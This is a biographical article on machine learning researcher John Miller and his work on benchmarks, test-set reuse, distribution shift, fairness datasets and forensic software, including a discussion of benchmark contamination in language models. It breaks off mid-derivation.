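# John Miller: machine learning researcher on benchmarks, distribution shift and strategic behaviour

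## Career, collaborators and research record

John Patterson Miller is a machine learning researcher who has published mostly on benchmarks, the shared datasets with fixed scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, Miller examined whether models that do better on a benchmark also do better elsewhere. Its largest study, "Accuracy on the Line" (2021), on which Miller is first author, relates models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data. Miller has also studied people who change their behaviour because a model is making decisions about them.

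Almost all of this research is joint work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Miller as *John Miller 0001*, partly to distinguish him from others with the same name. His entry includes sixteen conference papers from 2015 to 2022, all co-authored.

### Stanford and Baidu

According to Miller's personal homepage, Miller earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in electrical engineering at Stanford, and did research there with Percy Liang and Tim Roughgarden. Roughgarden, who works on algorithms, supervised a summer research project in 2014. Liang introduced Miller to machine learning, and Miller credits Kelvin Guu, another member of the Stanford group, with teaching the practical side of running experiments.

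The next year, the three published *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (Guu, Miller and Liang, 2015). Knowledge graphs are databases that store facts as links between things, such as Tad Lincoln, *parents*, Abraham Lincoln. They have gaps. Freebase, a large one, had an entry for Tad Lincoln but did not record his ethnicity. Existing models filled gaps by giving every entity a vector (a list of numbers) and every relation an operation on vectors, so that applying *parents* to Tad's vector should give a vector near his father's. A question such as "Where did Tad Lincoln's parents live?" needs two of these operations in a row, and the models did badly on such questions because errors accumulated with each step.

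The remedy was to train on whole paths through the graph as well as on single links. On Freebase, one standard model ranked the right answer above 58% of the wrong ones on average when trained on single links, and above 83.5% after path training. Good performance on single facts was a poor guide to performance on chains of them, even when every link in the chain had appeared in the training data. On those questions, the same model scored 49.3% when trained on single links, about what guessing would give, and 82.1% after path training.

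Miller also wrote software at Stanford for CVXPY, a Python tool for convex optimisation, which covers minimisation problems where any local minimum is also the global one. Users write a problem in ordinary mathematical notation, and CVXPY translates it into the matrices that a solver needs. According to its PyPI download page, *CVXcanon* is a C++ library that handles the matrix-building step, with a speed-up of three to ten times on most problems. Miller writes "I wrote CVXCanon" on a personal homepage, but the download page lists three Stanford contacts, including Miller, so the credit is probably shared. *CVXR* (2017), a paper on a sister package for the statistics language R, also lists Miller among the software contributors in its acknowledgments. In *CVXPY 1.9*, Zhang, Nobel and colleagues (2026) call CVXPY's C++ backend deprecated and describe Python code meant to replace it.

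Miller worked at the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company, from 2016 to 2017. The main product of that period was Deep Voice, a series of systems that turn text into speech. *Deep Voice* (Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2017) kept the structure of a traditional text-to-speech system but used a neural network for each stage. One network converts spelling into phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), another predicts how long each sound lasts and at what pitch, and a last one generates the audio. A further network marks where sounds begin and end in the training recordings. Generating the audio was the bottleneck, because it used a variant of WaveNet, a network that produces audio one sample at a time, and earlier implementations took minutes to make a second of sound. The Baidu team's code ran up to 400 times faster, enough for speech in real time, though with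 some loss of quality. Listeners' ratings also fell when the system had to predict durations and pitch instead of copying them from a recording, and the team acknowledged that it had made no real advance in predicting them.

Two sequels followed within the year. In *Deep Voice 2*, Arık, Diamos and colleagues (2017) gave each speaker a short vector and shared nearly everything else in the model between speakers. One system could then learn hundreds of voices from less than half an hour of recordings each. Ping, Peng and colleagues (2017) trained *Deep Voice 3* on 820 hours of audio from 2,484 speakers. The first two Deep Voice papers list authors alphabetically and the third lists them in reverse alphabetical order, so author order does not indicate how much Miller contributed to any of the three.

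### Berkeley and the stable recurrent models paper

Deep Voice 3 had dropped recurrent networks because they read a sequence one item at a time, updating a running memory, which slows training. Other teams were also replacing them in translation and language modelling, often with no loss of quality. Miller moved to Berkeley in 2017, and in a first paper there he and Moritz Hardt tried to explain why recurrent networks could be replaced.

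Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, write the memory after step $t$ as $h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new input and $\phi$ is the rule the network has learned. They define the model as *stable* if there is some number $\lambda$ below 1 such that, for every input $x$ and every pair of memories $h$ and $h'$,

$$\|\phi(h, x) - \phi(h', x)\| \le \lambda \|h - h'\|.$$

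Two copies of the network that start with different memories and then process the same text grow more alike at every step. With $\lambda = 0.9$, fifty steps shrink the difference between them to about half a percent of its original size. A stable model therefore has no long-term memory. It also avoids exploding gradients, a failure in which the signals that guide training grow without limit.

If old inputs lose their influence on a recurrent model, a feed-forward network, which sees only the last $k$ inputs and has no running memory, should give nearly the same predictions. For a model that has already finished training, the proof is short, and the required window grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. Training is harder to analyze because the two versions follow slightly different gradients, and small differences might build up over thousands of updates and make the networks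 very different. Miller and Hardt proved that this does not happen for stable models, provided that the size of the updates shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at step $t$. They acknowledge that this is faster than many practitioners would choose, and they give examples where slower schedules break the bound.

Miller and Hardt tested whether requiring a recurrent network to be stable reduces its performance. They trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs (a more elaborate recurrent design) on four tasks, then retrained the same models with stability enforced.

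| Task and measure | Simple network, unconstrained | Simple network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries (F1, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting the next word (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
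| Predicting the next character (bits, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The simple networks lost almost nothing, but the LSTMs lost a good deal on both language tasks. Miller and Hardt call this gap illusory because the unconstrained LSTMs were stable in the weaker sense that differences in memory shrank on real text over blocks of roughly 80 to 100 steps. This is good evidence that those LSTMs were not using very long memories, but the constrained LSTMs still predicted words less well, and Miller and Hardt acknowledge that the constraint may remove some capacity the task needs. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the stable models, which used settings tuned for the unconstrained ones. Miller and Hardt conjecture that feed-forward networks can approximate any recurrent network trained in practice, but they do not call recurrence unnecessary, partly because their window-based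 substitute needs $k$ times as many weights.

### The dissertation's question

Hardt and Benjamin Recht co-chaired the dissertation committee, and Joshua Blumenstock was its third member. Miller received the PhD in August 2022. In the acknowledgments, Miller calls Ludwig Schmidt "a de facto third advisor" in the later years. According to the acknowledgments, Schmidt's demands for rigorous experiments permanently changed how Miller approaches science, Recht pushed Miller away from theoretical abstraction, and Hardt introduced Miller to causal inference and statistical validity.

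Miller traces machine learning's reliance on benchmarks to the 1980s, when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, and the speech researcher Fred Jelinek wanted a numerical measure of progress that funders could trust. By 2022, the best accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, had risen to 91%, from 63% in 2012. In deployment, however, models that detected pneumonia or sepsis at one hospital failed at another, speech recognisers made more errors on minority speakers, and house-price models had led to nine-figure losses. Miller's dissertation therefore tested whether progress on benchmarks means progress more generally.

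Suppose a supermarket wants a camera at the till to recognise fruit. Staff in one branch take 10,000 photographs, train a model on 9,000 and keep back the other 1,000 as a *test set*. If the supermarket publishes the photographs with a scoring rule and invites other firms to compete, it has made a *benchmark*. Suppose the winning model gets 95% of new photographs from the same branch right, which is its *in-distribution (ID) accuracy*. In a second branch, with yellower lighting and other varieties of apple, it gets 80% right, which is its *out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy*. The change in lighting and stock is a *distribution shift*.

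If the competing firms check their scores on the same 1,000 photographs after every adjustment, they may end up with models that suit those photographs and not fruit in general. The published score then overstates even the ID accuracy. This is *adaptive overfitting*, which Miller treats as a question of *statistical validity*. Whether the result carries over to the second branch is a question of *external validity*. Miller concludes in his dissertation that benchmark scores are mostly statistically valid but often lack external validity.

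### Who worked on what

Hardt co-authored eight of the eleven conference papers from Miller's Berkeley years. Schmidt co-authored six, all about data, test scores or the scrutiny of software. Miller wrote the theory papers with Hardt's students. Smitha Milli worked on strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic worked on performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is later applied to. Liang, Miller's mentor at Stanford, later co-authored "Accuracy on the Line".

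| Theme | Published | Co-authors, from dblp |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of test sets | 2019 | Horia Mania, Rebecca Roelofs, Vaishaal Shankar, Sara Fridovich-Keil, Schmidt, Hardt, Recht |
| Question answering on new text | 2020 | Karl Krauth, Recht, Schmidt |
| Adapting models to shifted data | 2020 | Yu Sun, Xiaolong Wang, Zhuang Liu, Alexei Efros, Hardt |
| "Accuracy on the Line" | 2021 | Rohan Taori, Aditi Raghunathan, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Shankar, Liang, Yair Carmon, Schmidt |
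| Census data for fairness research | 2021 | Frances Ding, Hardt, Schmidt |
| Software used as evidence in court | 2022 | Rediet Abebe, Angela Jin, Rebecca Wexler, Hardt, Schmidt |
| Strategic classification | 2019–2020 | Milli, Anca Dragan, Hardt |
| Performative prediction | 2021 | Perdomo, Zrnic |

Two items are not in the table. WhyNot, a simulation package for testing causal inference methods, takes up the last chapter of the dissertation, and Miller claims to be its main contributor. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023), a test of language models, lists a "John Miller" among its several hundred authors. The name is too common to be strong evidence that this is the same person, although Krauth and Schmidt are also listed.

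### After the doctorate

dblp, as of May 2025, has nothing by Miller after 2023, and the public traces since then are slight. On copies of the homepage stored in July and September 2025, Miller uses two descriptions, "Machine learning researcher" and "Quantitative trader" (someone who trades in financial markets with statistical models), and names no firm. Hardt, who keeps a web page of former students, lists Miller at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That line was there in October 2025 and was still there in October 2026, with no job title or starting date. Trading first and Anthropic second is the likelier order, but it is an inference from when the copies were stored, and the dates of both moves are unknown. The homepage could easily have been out of date.

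Miller does not comment on AI safety or AI governance as such on his homepage or in the introduction to his dissertation, and his views cannot be inferred from the name of his employer.

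## Rebuilt datasets and the reliability of test scores

A test set gives a trustworthy estimate of accuracy only if nobody used it to choose the model. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain that if a team fixes $k$ models in advance and scores them all on $n$ test examples, the likely error in those scores is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, that is under 3 percentage points, ignoring constants. If the team looks at each score before building the next model, the error can grow to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, or about 32 points for the same numbers. A team could produce an error that large by submitting random guesses, keeping the ones that beat chance on the test set and combining them by vote. The combined model would score well on the test set but do no better than chance on new examples.

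By 2019, researchers had been adjusting their models to the same few test sets for years. It was reasonable to suspect that much of the reported progress was adaptive overfitting, in which scores rise on a reused test set but not on new data. To look for it, Miller and several Berkeley colleagues wrote new test questions, compared public and hidden scores in competitions, and worked out how much the similarity between models limits this overfitting.

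### New questions for old models

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, consists of Wikipedia passages, questions about them, and the stretch of each passage that answers the question. The best scores rose by more than 40 points in four years. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, then

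$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A model that answers "eleven" when the reference is "eleven kids" has $P = 1$ and $R = 1/2$, so it scores 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. The reported score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's original procedure on four sources of text. The first was 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, in the versions online around SQuAD's release. The others were New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths to the original and hired crowdworkers with the same instructions, screen layout and inflation-adjusted pay. One worker wrote up to five questions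 per paragraph, and at least two others answered them.

SQuAD's organisers had required every team to upload its working model to a platform called CodaLab, so Miller and colleagues could rerun more than 100 leaderboard models with their original weights, settings and software. If they had retrained the models, a lower score might have come from the retraining rather than the new questions.

Even with unchanged models, a score can differ between two test sets for several reasons. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ be a model's measured error on the original and the new test set, and let $t_{\text{old}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ be the true error it would have on unlimited examples from the same two sources. Miller and colleagues split the difference in measured error into three parts:

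$$m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(m_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(t_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{new}})}_{\text{generalization gap}}.$$

The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning to the original test set, and the distribution gap is the effect of moving to a different kind of text. The generalization gap is the effect of random variation in the new sample. It is small here, because the margin of error for a model on the new Wikipedia set was about 0.6 points.

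| Source of new test set | Questions | Average drop, models (F1) | Average drop, humans (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. If teams had been fitting the old test set, new scores should have levelled off while old scores kept rising, but the two rose together in a nearly straight line. The best models did lose slightly more than the weakest. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while AllenNLP BiDAF, an early model, lost 0.7. Overfitting would produce that pattern, but the human volunteers, who had not been tuned to the test, also lost 2.7 points. Slightly harder or messier questions are the likelier cause.

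The other three sources show a failure of external validity. Models lost far more than people did on Reddit and Amazon text, so the new questions cannot simply have been unanswerable. The people tested were the paper's graduate student and postdoc authors, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set after 500 practice questions with feedback. Because they were few and knew the dataset well, their scores are a strong baseline but a poor guide to how ordinary readers would do. Comparing how far scores fell is more reliable than comparing the scores themselves, because the same people answered questions from every source.

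Miller and colleagues could not explain why Reddit was so much harder for models than the New York Times. They sorted questions by answer type, by grammatical difference between question and passage, and by the reasoning required, but none of these accounted for more than a small part of the drops in score. More varied training data helped some models. The best of a group trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others in the group were hardly more robust. Models mostly kept their ranking when the text changed, a pattern Miller later studied on a much larger scale in "Accuracy on the Line".

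### Why reuse did so little harm

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), which Miller co-authored, extended the analysis beyond SQuAD to 120 classification competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so any difference between the two scores beyond chance should come from adaptation to the public part.

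In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly always close, even where contestants had made as many as 35,000 submissions. The five with the largest average gaps all had other defects. One had a split that was not random, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had recordings from only seven people. Some overfitting probably occurred. Among the top tenth of submissions to an insurance competition, public scores were about a percentage point higher than private ones, and statistical tests on several competitions found larger gaps than chance alone would usually produce. Roelofs and colleagues judged these effects too small to change who did well, and suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. For the other 86 competitions, Kaggle had released too little detail to calculate margins of error, so the evidence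 is weaker.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of competitions, describes its authors as deeply surprised by the finding that test-set reuse was not the main problem. Reuse can still do harm in some settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches for a model's best settings and reports that about 60% of them showed no overtuning, while the rest did.

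Mania and colleagues offered one explanation for the absence of overfitting, which is that models tend to make similar mistakes. When many models are tested, one can score misleadingly well by chance, but this is less likely when the models are similar than when they are unrelated. Across 66 models for ImageNet, the photograph-recognition benchmark, two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%.

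The mathematical version replaces the full list of models with a smaller set of representatives. Every model must agree with its representatives, in the sense of being right or wrong together, on at least a share $\eta$ of examples. (Each model needs one representative that is no more accurate than it is and one that is no less accurate.) If $N_\eta$ representatives are enough, and the $k$ models were fixed in advance, the probability that any score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

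$$2N_\eta\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2} + 2k\, e^{-\frac{n\varepsilon}{4}\log\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{4(1-\eta)}\right)}.$$

The first term is the risk that a representative's score is badly off, and it depends on the number of representatives rather than the number of models. The second is the risk that the sampling error in a model's score differs sharply from the sampling error in its representative's. It still contains $k$, but it shrinks quickly as $\eta$ approaches 1.

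Mania and colleagues asked how many models a team could score on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with 95% confidence that every result was within one percentage point of the truth. A standard calculation that ignores similarity between models gives 257,397. Accounting for similarity multiplies this by about four. The number reaches 100 million if some images are also assumed to be easy for every model and mistakes on the rest to be independent, which they acknowledge is not quite true.

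These counts are for models chosen in advance, whereas adaptive overfitting comes from models chosen in response to earlier scores. The theory extends to that case only if every model the team could have built, after any possible sequence of scores, is close to one of a few representatives. Mania and colleagues did not establish this for real teams, but they did check an automated search that reacts to its own results. Its models agreed on about 97.5% of images in CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. However, the models were so accurate that they would have agreed on about 94% even if their mistakes were unrelated. Similarity is probably part of the explanation, and Mania and colleagues present it as one of several. Others are that researchers mostly react only when a model beats the previous best, and that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit.

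*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies the question in AI agents that do machine learning research. It builds on Arora and Zhang's proposal to measure how much information is needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing learned from the test set. A short description can contain only a little information about the test set.

### When the test is in the training data

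SQuAD's test answers and Kaggle's test labels were hidden from contestants, so information about them could leak only through scores. Language models, however, train on huge collections of web text, which may contain the test questions and answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists independence between the test data and the model as the first condition for a valid score, and training on the test data violates that condition.

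SQuAD has a secret test set and a public development set with answers. In the SQuAD study, nearly all models scored about the same on both, but three did much better on the development set, and all three had trained on it.

Leaks of test questions are harder to trace with language models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways they happen: copied benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, later training data written in the style of a benchmark, and deliberate cheating. Paraphrased and translated questions also count as leaks, and a search for exact copies will miss them.

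The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect cheating. A model that researchers had deliberately trained on the test for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell 17 places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination was mostly shared among the public models, so it raised scores without changing the order. But these models came from the period of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which are old by late-2026 standards.

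*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that leakage of test questions varies much more among newer models. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Some recited other test questions, with answers, that were nowhere in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, against 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four, at 85.2, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong. That correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those questions unaided, so its true fall in the ranking may be smaller. Still, a five-point lead is hard to trust when one model has memorised most of several tests and its rivals have not.

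The two findings are compatible, because contamination leaves rankings intact only when it is roughly equal across models. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) likewise reports that contamination raised scores widely but unevenly, so two similar scores may not be equally trustworthy. The reassuring results from SQuAD and Kaggle therefore apply to repeated use of a test whose answers stay out of the training data, but not to public benchmarks for current language models.

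Hardt, in an undated article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. This should help when some models have already been trained more on similar problems. It seems less likely to help when a model has memorised the test answers, since training the other models does not remove that advantage. New questions, as in the SQuAD study, are a more direct check, but they take a lot of work to produce and stay new only until someone publishes them.

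### An old census table and measured fairness

A benchmark can also mislead even when its scores are accurate, because of how its makers set up the task. UCI Adult is a table of data on 48,842 people from a US census survey, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It became a standard test for methods meant to make predictions fairer between groups, and more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it by 2021. Its documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several different surveys.

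In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) identified the survey behind Adult and rebuilt the table. Miller was one of four authors, listed alphabetically, and the study became chapter 5 of his dissertation. The team started from the 1994 edition of the Current Population Survey's annual supplement, which had more than 400 possible variables to match to Adult's 15 columns. For each column in turn, they translated a candidate variable into Adult's coding and accepted it only if every row in Adult had a counterpart with the same values in that column and all the columns already matched. Thirteen columns matched exactly, and a fourteenth, country of origin, almost did. The fifteenth was a statistical weight they did not need. The rebuilt table has 49,531 people and, unlike the original, includes their actual incomes.

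Ding and colleagues had actual incomes, so they could move the $50,000 threshold. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and 76% of people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A model can therefore do well on Black people and women by nearly always predicting a low income. A standard model was right for 85% of everyone, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, whereas models elsewhere often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

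They then measured fairness at thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000, using two common definitions. *Demographic parity* requires a model to predict a high income equally often in each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to identify the same share of the actual high earners in each group. The size of the violations and the accuracy lost by correcting them both changed with the threshold. Enforcing either definition reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Researchers who used only the standard threshold may have underestimated how much enforcing fairness usually reduces accuracy.

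As a replacement, Ding and colleagues released Folktables, a Python package that turns data from the larger American Community Survey into prediction tasks. It includes five predefined tasks: income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. Each covers all fifty states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 datasets per task, and users can define more tasks. The main income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can stand in for Adult, though other thresholds are available. By 2018 about 37% of the people in the data earned more than $50,000, so the threshold is less extreme than it was in Adult.

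In the first experiments on the income task, results varied widely by state. Enforcing demographic parity between racial groups by using a different cut-off score for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. Models trained in one state gave unpredictable results in another, and a model adjusted to be fair in its own state could be unfair elsewhere. Results varied less over time. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their fairness gaps hardly changed. National and state-by-state adjustments both removed nearly all of a gap of about 17 percentage points between White and Black people, but the state-by-state version was more accurate, at 80.2% against 79.2%.

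Ding and colleagues also argue that more data does not necessarily reduce disparities. The gap between White and Black people in the share of high earners identified was 14.8 points for a model trained on 1.6 million people from 2018, compared with 11.5 points for one trained on the 1994 table. This comparison is weaker than the others because the data come from two different surveys and $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 than in 1994.

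All the data are from the United States, a limit that Ding and colleagues acknowledge. The Adult dataset also remained in use. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes it because it had become a de facto standard in the field, and adds three of the new tasks.

### Software as a witness

An average score is especially unhelpful to someone on trial. US prosecutors use statistical software to match DNA, locate gunshots and compare marks on bullets. One common type, probabilistic genotyping, compares DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people, with the defendant's. It estimates how much more probable the crime-scene sample would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if a random stranger had. The maker of STRmix, one such program, reported that it had been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide. In a high-profile 2016 case, two leading programs produced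 different conclusions from the same sample.

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022), which Miller wrote with other computer scientists and a legal scholar, argues that defence lawyers cannot properly challenge such results. Reading the source code can reveal programming mistakes but not error rates. Validation studies do measure error rates, but they often come from people with a stake in the product. The chief executive of the company behind TrueAllele, another DNA program, co-authored seven of the eight validation studies listed in a government review. Even an independent study may use samples unlike the one in the case. Suppose a program is right for 99% of mixtures and always wrong for the other 1%. If the defendant's sample belongs to the 1%, the result will be wrong despite the program's high average accuracy.

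Their proposal, *robust adversarial testing*, lets the defence choose both the test cases and the standard for passing. The defence picks a family $F$ of distributions, each a type of input that resembles the sample in the case. It also picks a check, such as a maximum error rate. A tool $A$ passes if

$$\text{check}(A, Q) = \text{Pass} \quad \text{for every } Q \in F.$$

For a two-person mixture with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, the family of mixture types might include mixtures with that amount of DNA, mixtures processed on the same brand of equipment, and mixtures in which one person contributed two to four times as much as the other. The tool fails the whole test if it fails on any one type, and it fails on a type if there are too few examples to estimate the error rate with confidence. Whoever wants to use the software must therefore find the relevant evidence.

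This rule could also let a determined defence lawyer make almost any program fail by defining the types so narrowly that few examples exist. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that overly specific demands could rule out all statistical software. They expect judges to exclude irrelevant tests under the ordinary rules of evidence, but they do not settle what happens when the prosecution disputes the defence's choices. They also do not try the procedure on a real program, so it is unclear how often existing data would be enough.

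Testing also requires access, and the paper's recommendations on access are closer to a policy proposal than anything else Miller has co-authored. In one TrueAllele case, the company at first offered the defence only a read-only iPad and pen and paper for notes. Abebe and colleagues say that judges should not let companies use trade secrecy to withhold relevant information from the defence, and can protect the companies with confidentiality orders. They want defence lawyers to have access to forensic databases that the police can already search. They ask academics to write ready-made affidavits on each program's known weaknesses and to build testing tools that lawyers can reuse. They also call for public money to hire technical staff in public defenders' offices, like the Legal Aid Society's digital forensics unit in New York. They think neutral oversight bodies are useful too, but that only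 the defence has a duty to look for cases in which the software fails.

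## Comparing thousands of models: "Accuracy on the Line"

As in the SQuAD study, models' scores on rebuilt versions of ImageNet and other image benchmarks lay close to a straight line when plotted against their original scores. But a rebuilt test set is a mild distribution shift, and most models in those studies were neural networks. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the pattern also holds for larger shifts, other kinds of data and older learning methods.

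Existing theory was little help. Its standard results limit the difference between a model's accuracy on the training distribution $D$ and on a new distribution $D'$ by some measure $d$ of how far apart the two are:

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D').$$

If $d$ is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%. A second model with 95% ID accuracy could do worse than the first on the new data.

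### The experiment

For each pair of distributions, Miller and colleagues trained many models on data from the first. The models ranged from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and they differed in training set size, random seed and optimisation method. The team then measured each model's accuracy on a test set from each distribution and plotted the model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 test-set evaluations, some of them on copies of the models saved partway through training. The abstract of Miller's dissertation mentions 100,000 models, but that figure appears to be the number of evaluations.

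Both axes use the *probit transform*, $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% is much longer than the step from 50% to 51%. A straight line on these axes has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) = \text{slope} \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + \text{offset}.$$

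The fit is measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2: a close reconstruction of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2: a close reconstruction of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS: satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region of the world | 162 | 0.984 |
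| iWildCam-WILDS: animals photographed by automatic cameras | Photographs from cameras in new places | 66 pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, as above | As above | 63 trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The first three fits are very tight. On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the data only moved it along the line. The iWildCam fit for models trained from scratch is much looser, although Miller and colleagues list it with the precise trends.

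On Camelyon17-WILDS, the models' ID and OOD accuracies did not fall along a line. The task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue from a breast cancer patient contains tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suspected that patches from the same slide or hospital are so alike that the test set contains fewer independent examples than it seems to. When they filled a CIFAR-10 test set with near-copies, OOD scores became more erratic, but this is only indirect evidence about the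 tissue images.

### What pretraining changes

A pretrained model learns from another dataset before its developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on the target task. Pretraining on ImageNet raised both ID and OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a different line.

Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models trained on ImageNet learn to handle unfamiliar viewpoints because its images have varied camera angles. That would help with wildlife cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

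They also applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. These models formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10. The models still did slightly worse on the new images, so those images are probably a little harder too.

### A theorem about Gaussian data

To show how a line could arise, Miller and colleagues analysed a deliberately simple case. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d$ numerical features $x$. Within each class, the features follow a normal distribution centred on $y\mu$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

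$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants and $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. The model is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$ for some list of weights $\theta$. The weights may depend on the training data but not on $\Delta$.

In this setting, the classifier's ID accuracy is exactly $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$. Putting the shifted values into the same formula and taking the probit of both accuracies gives

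$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ and no offset. The second is the model's distance from that line. It is small because, when there are many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its size is at most

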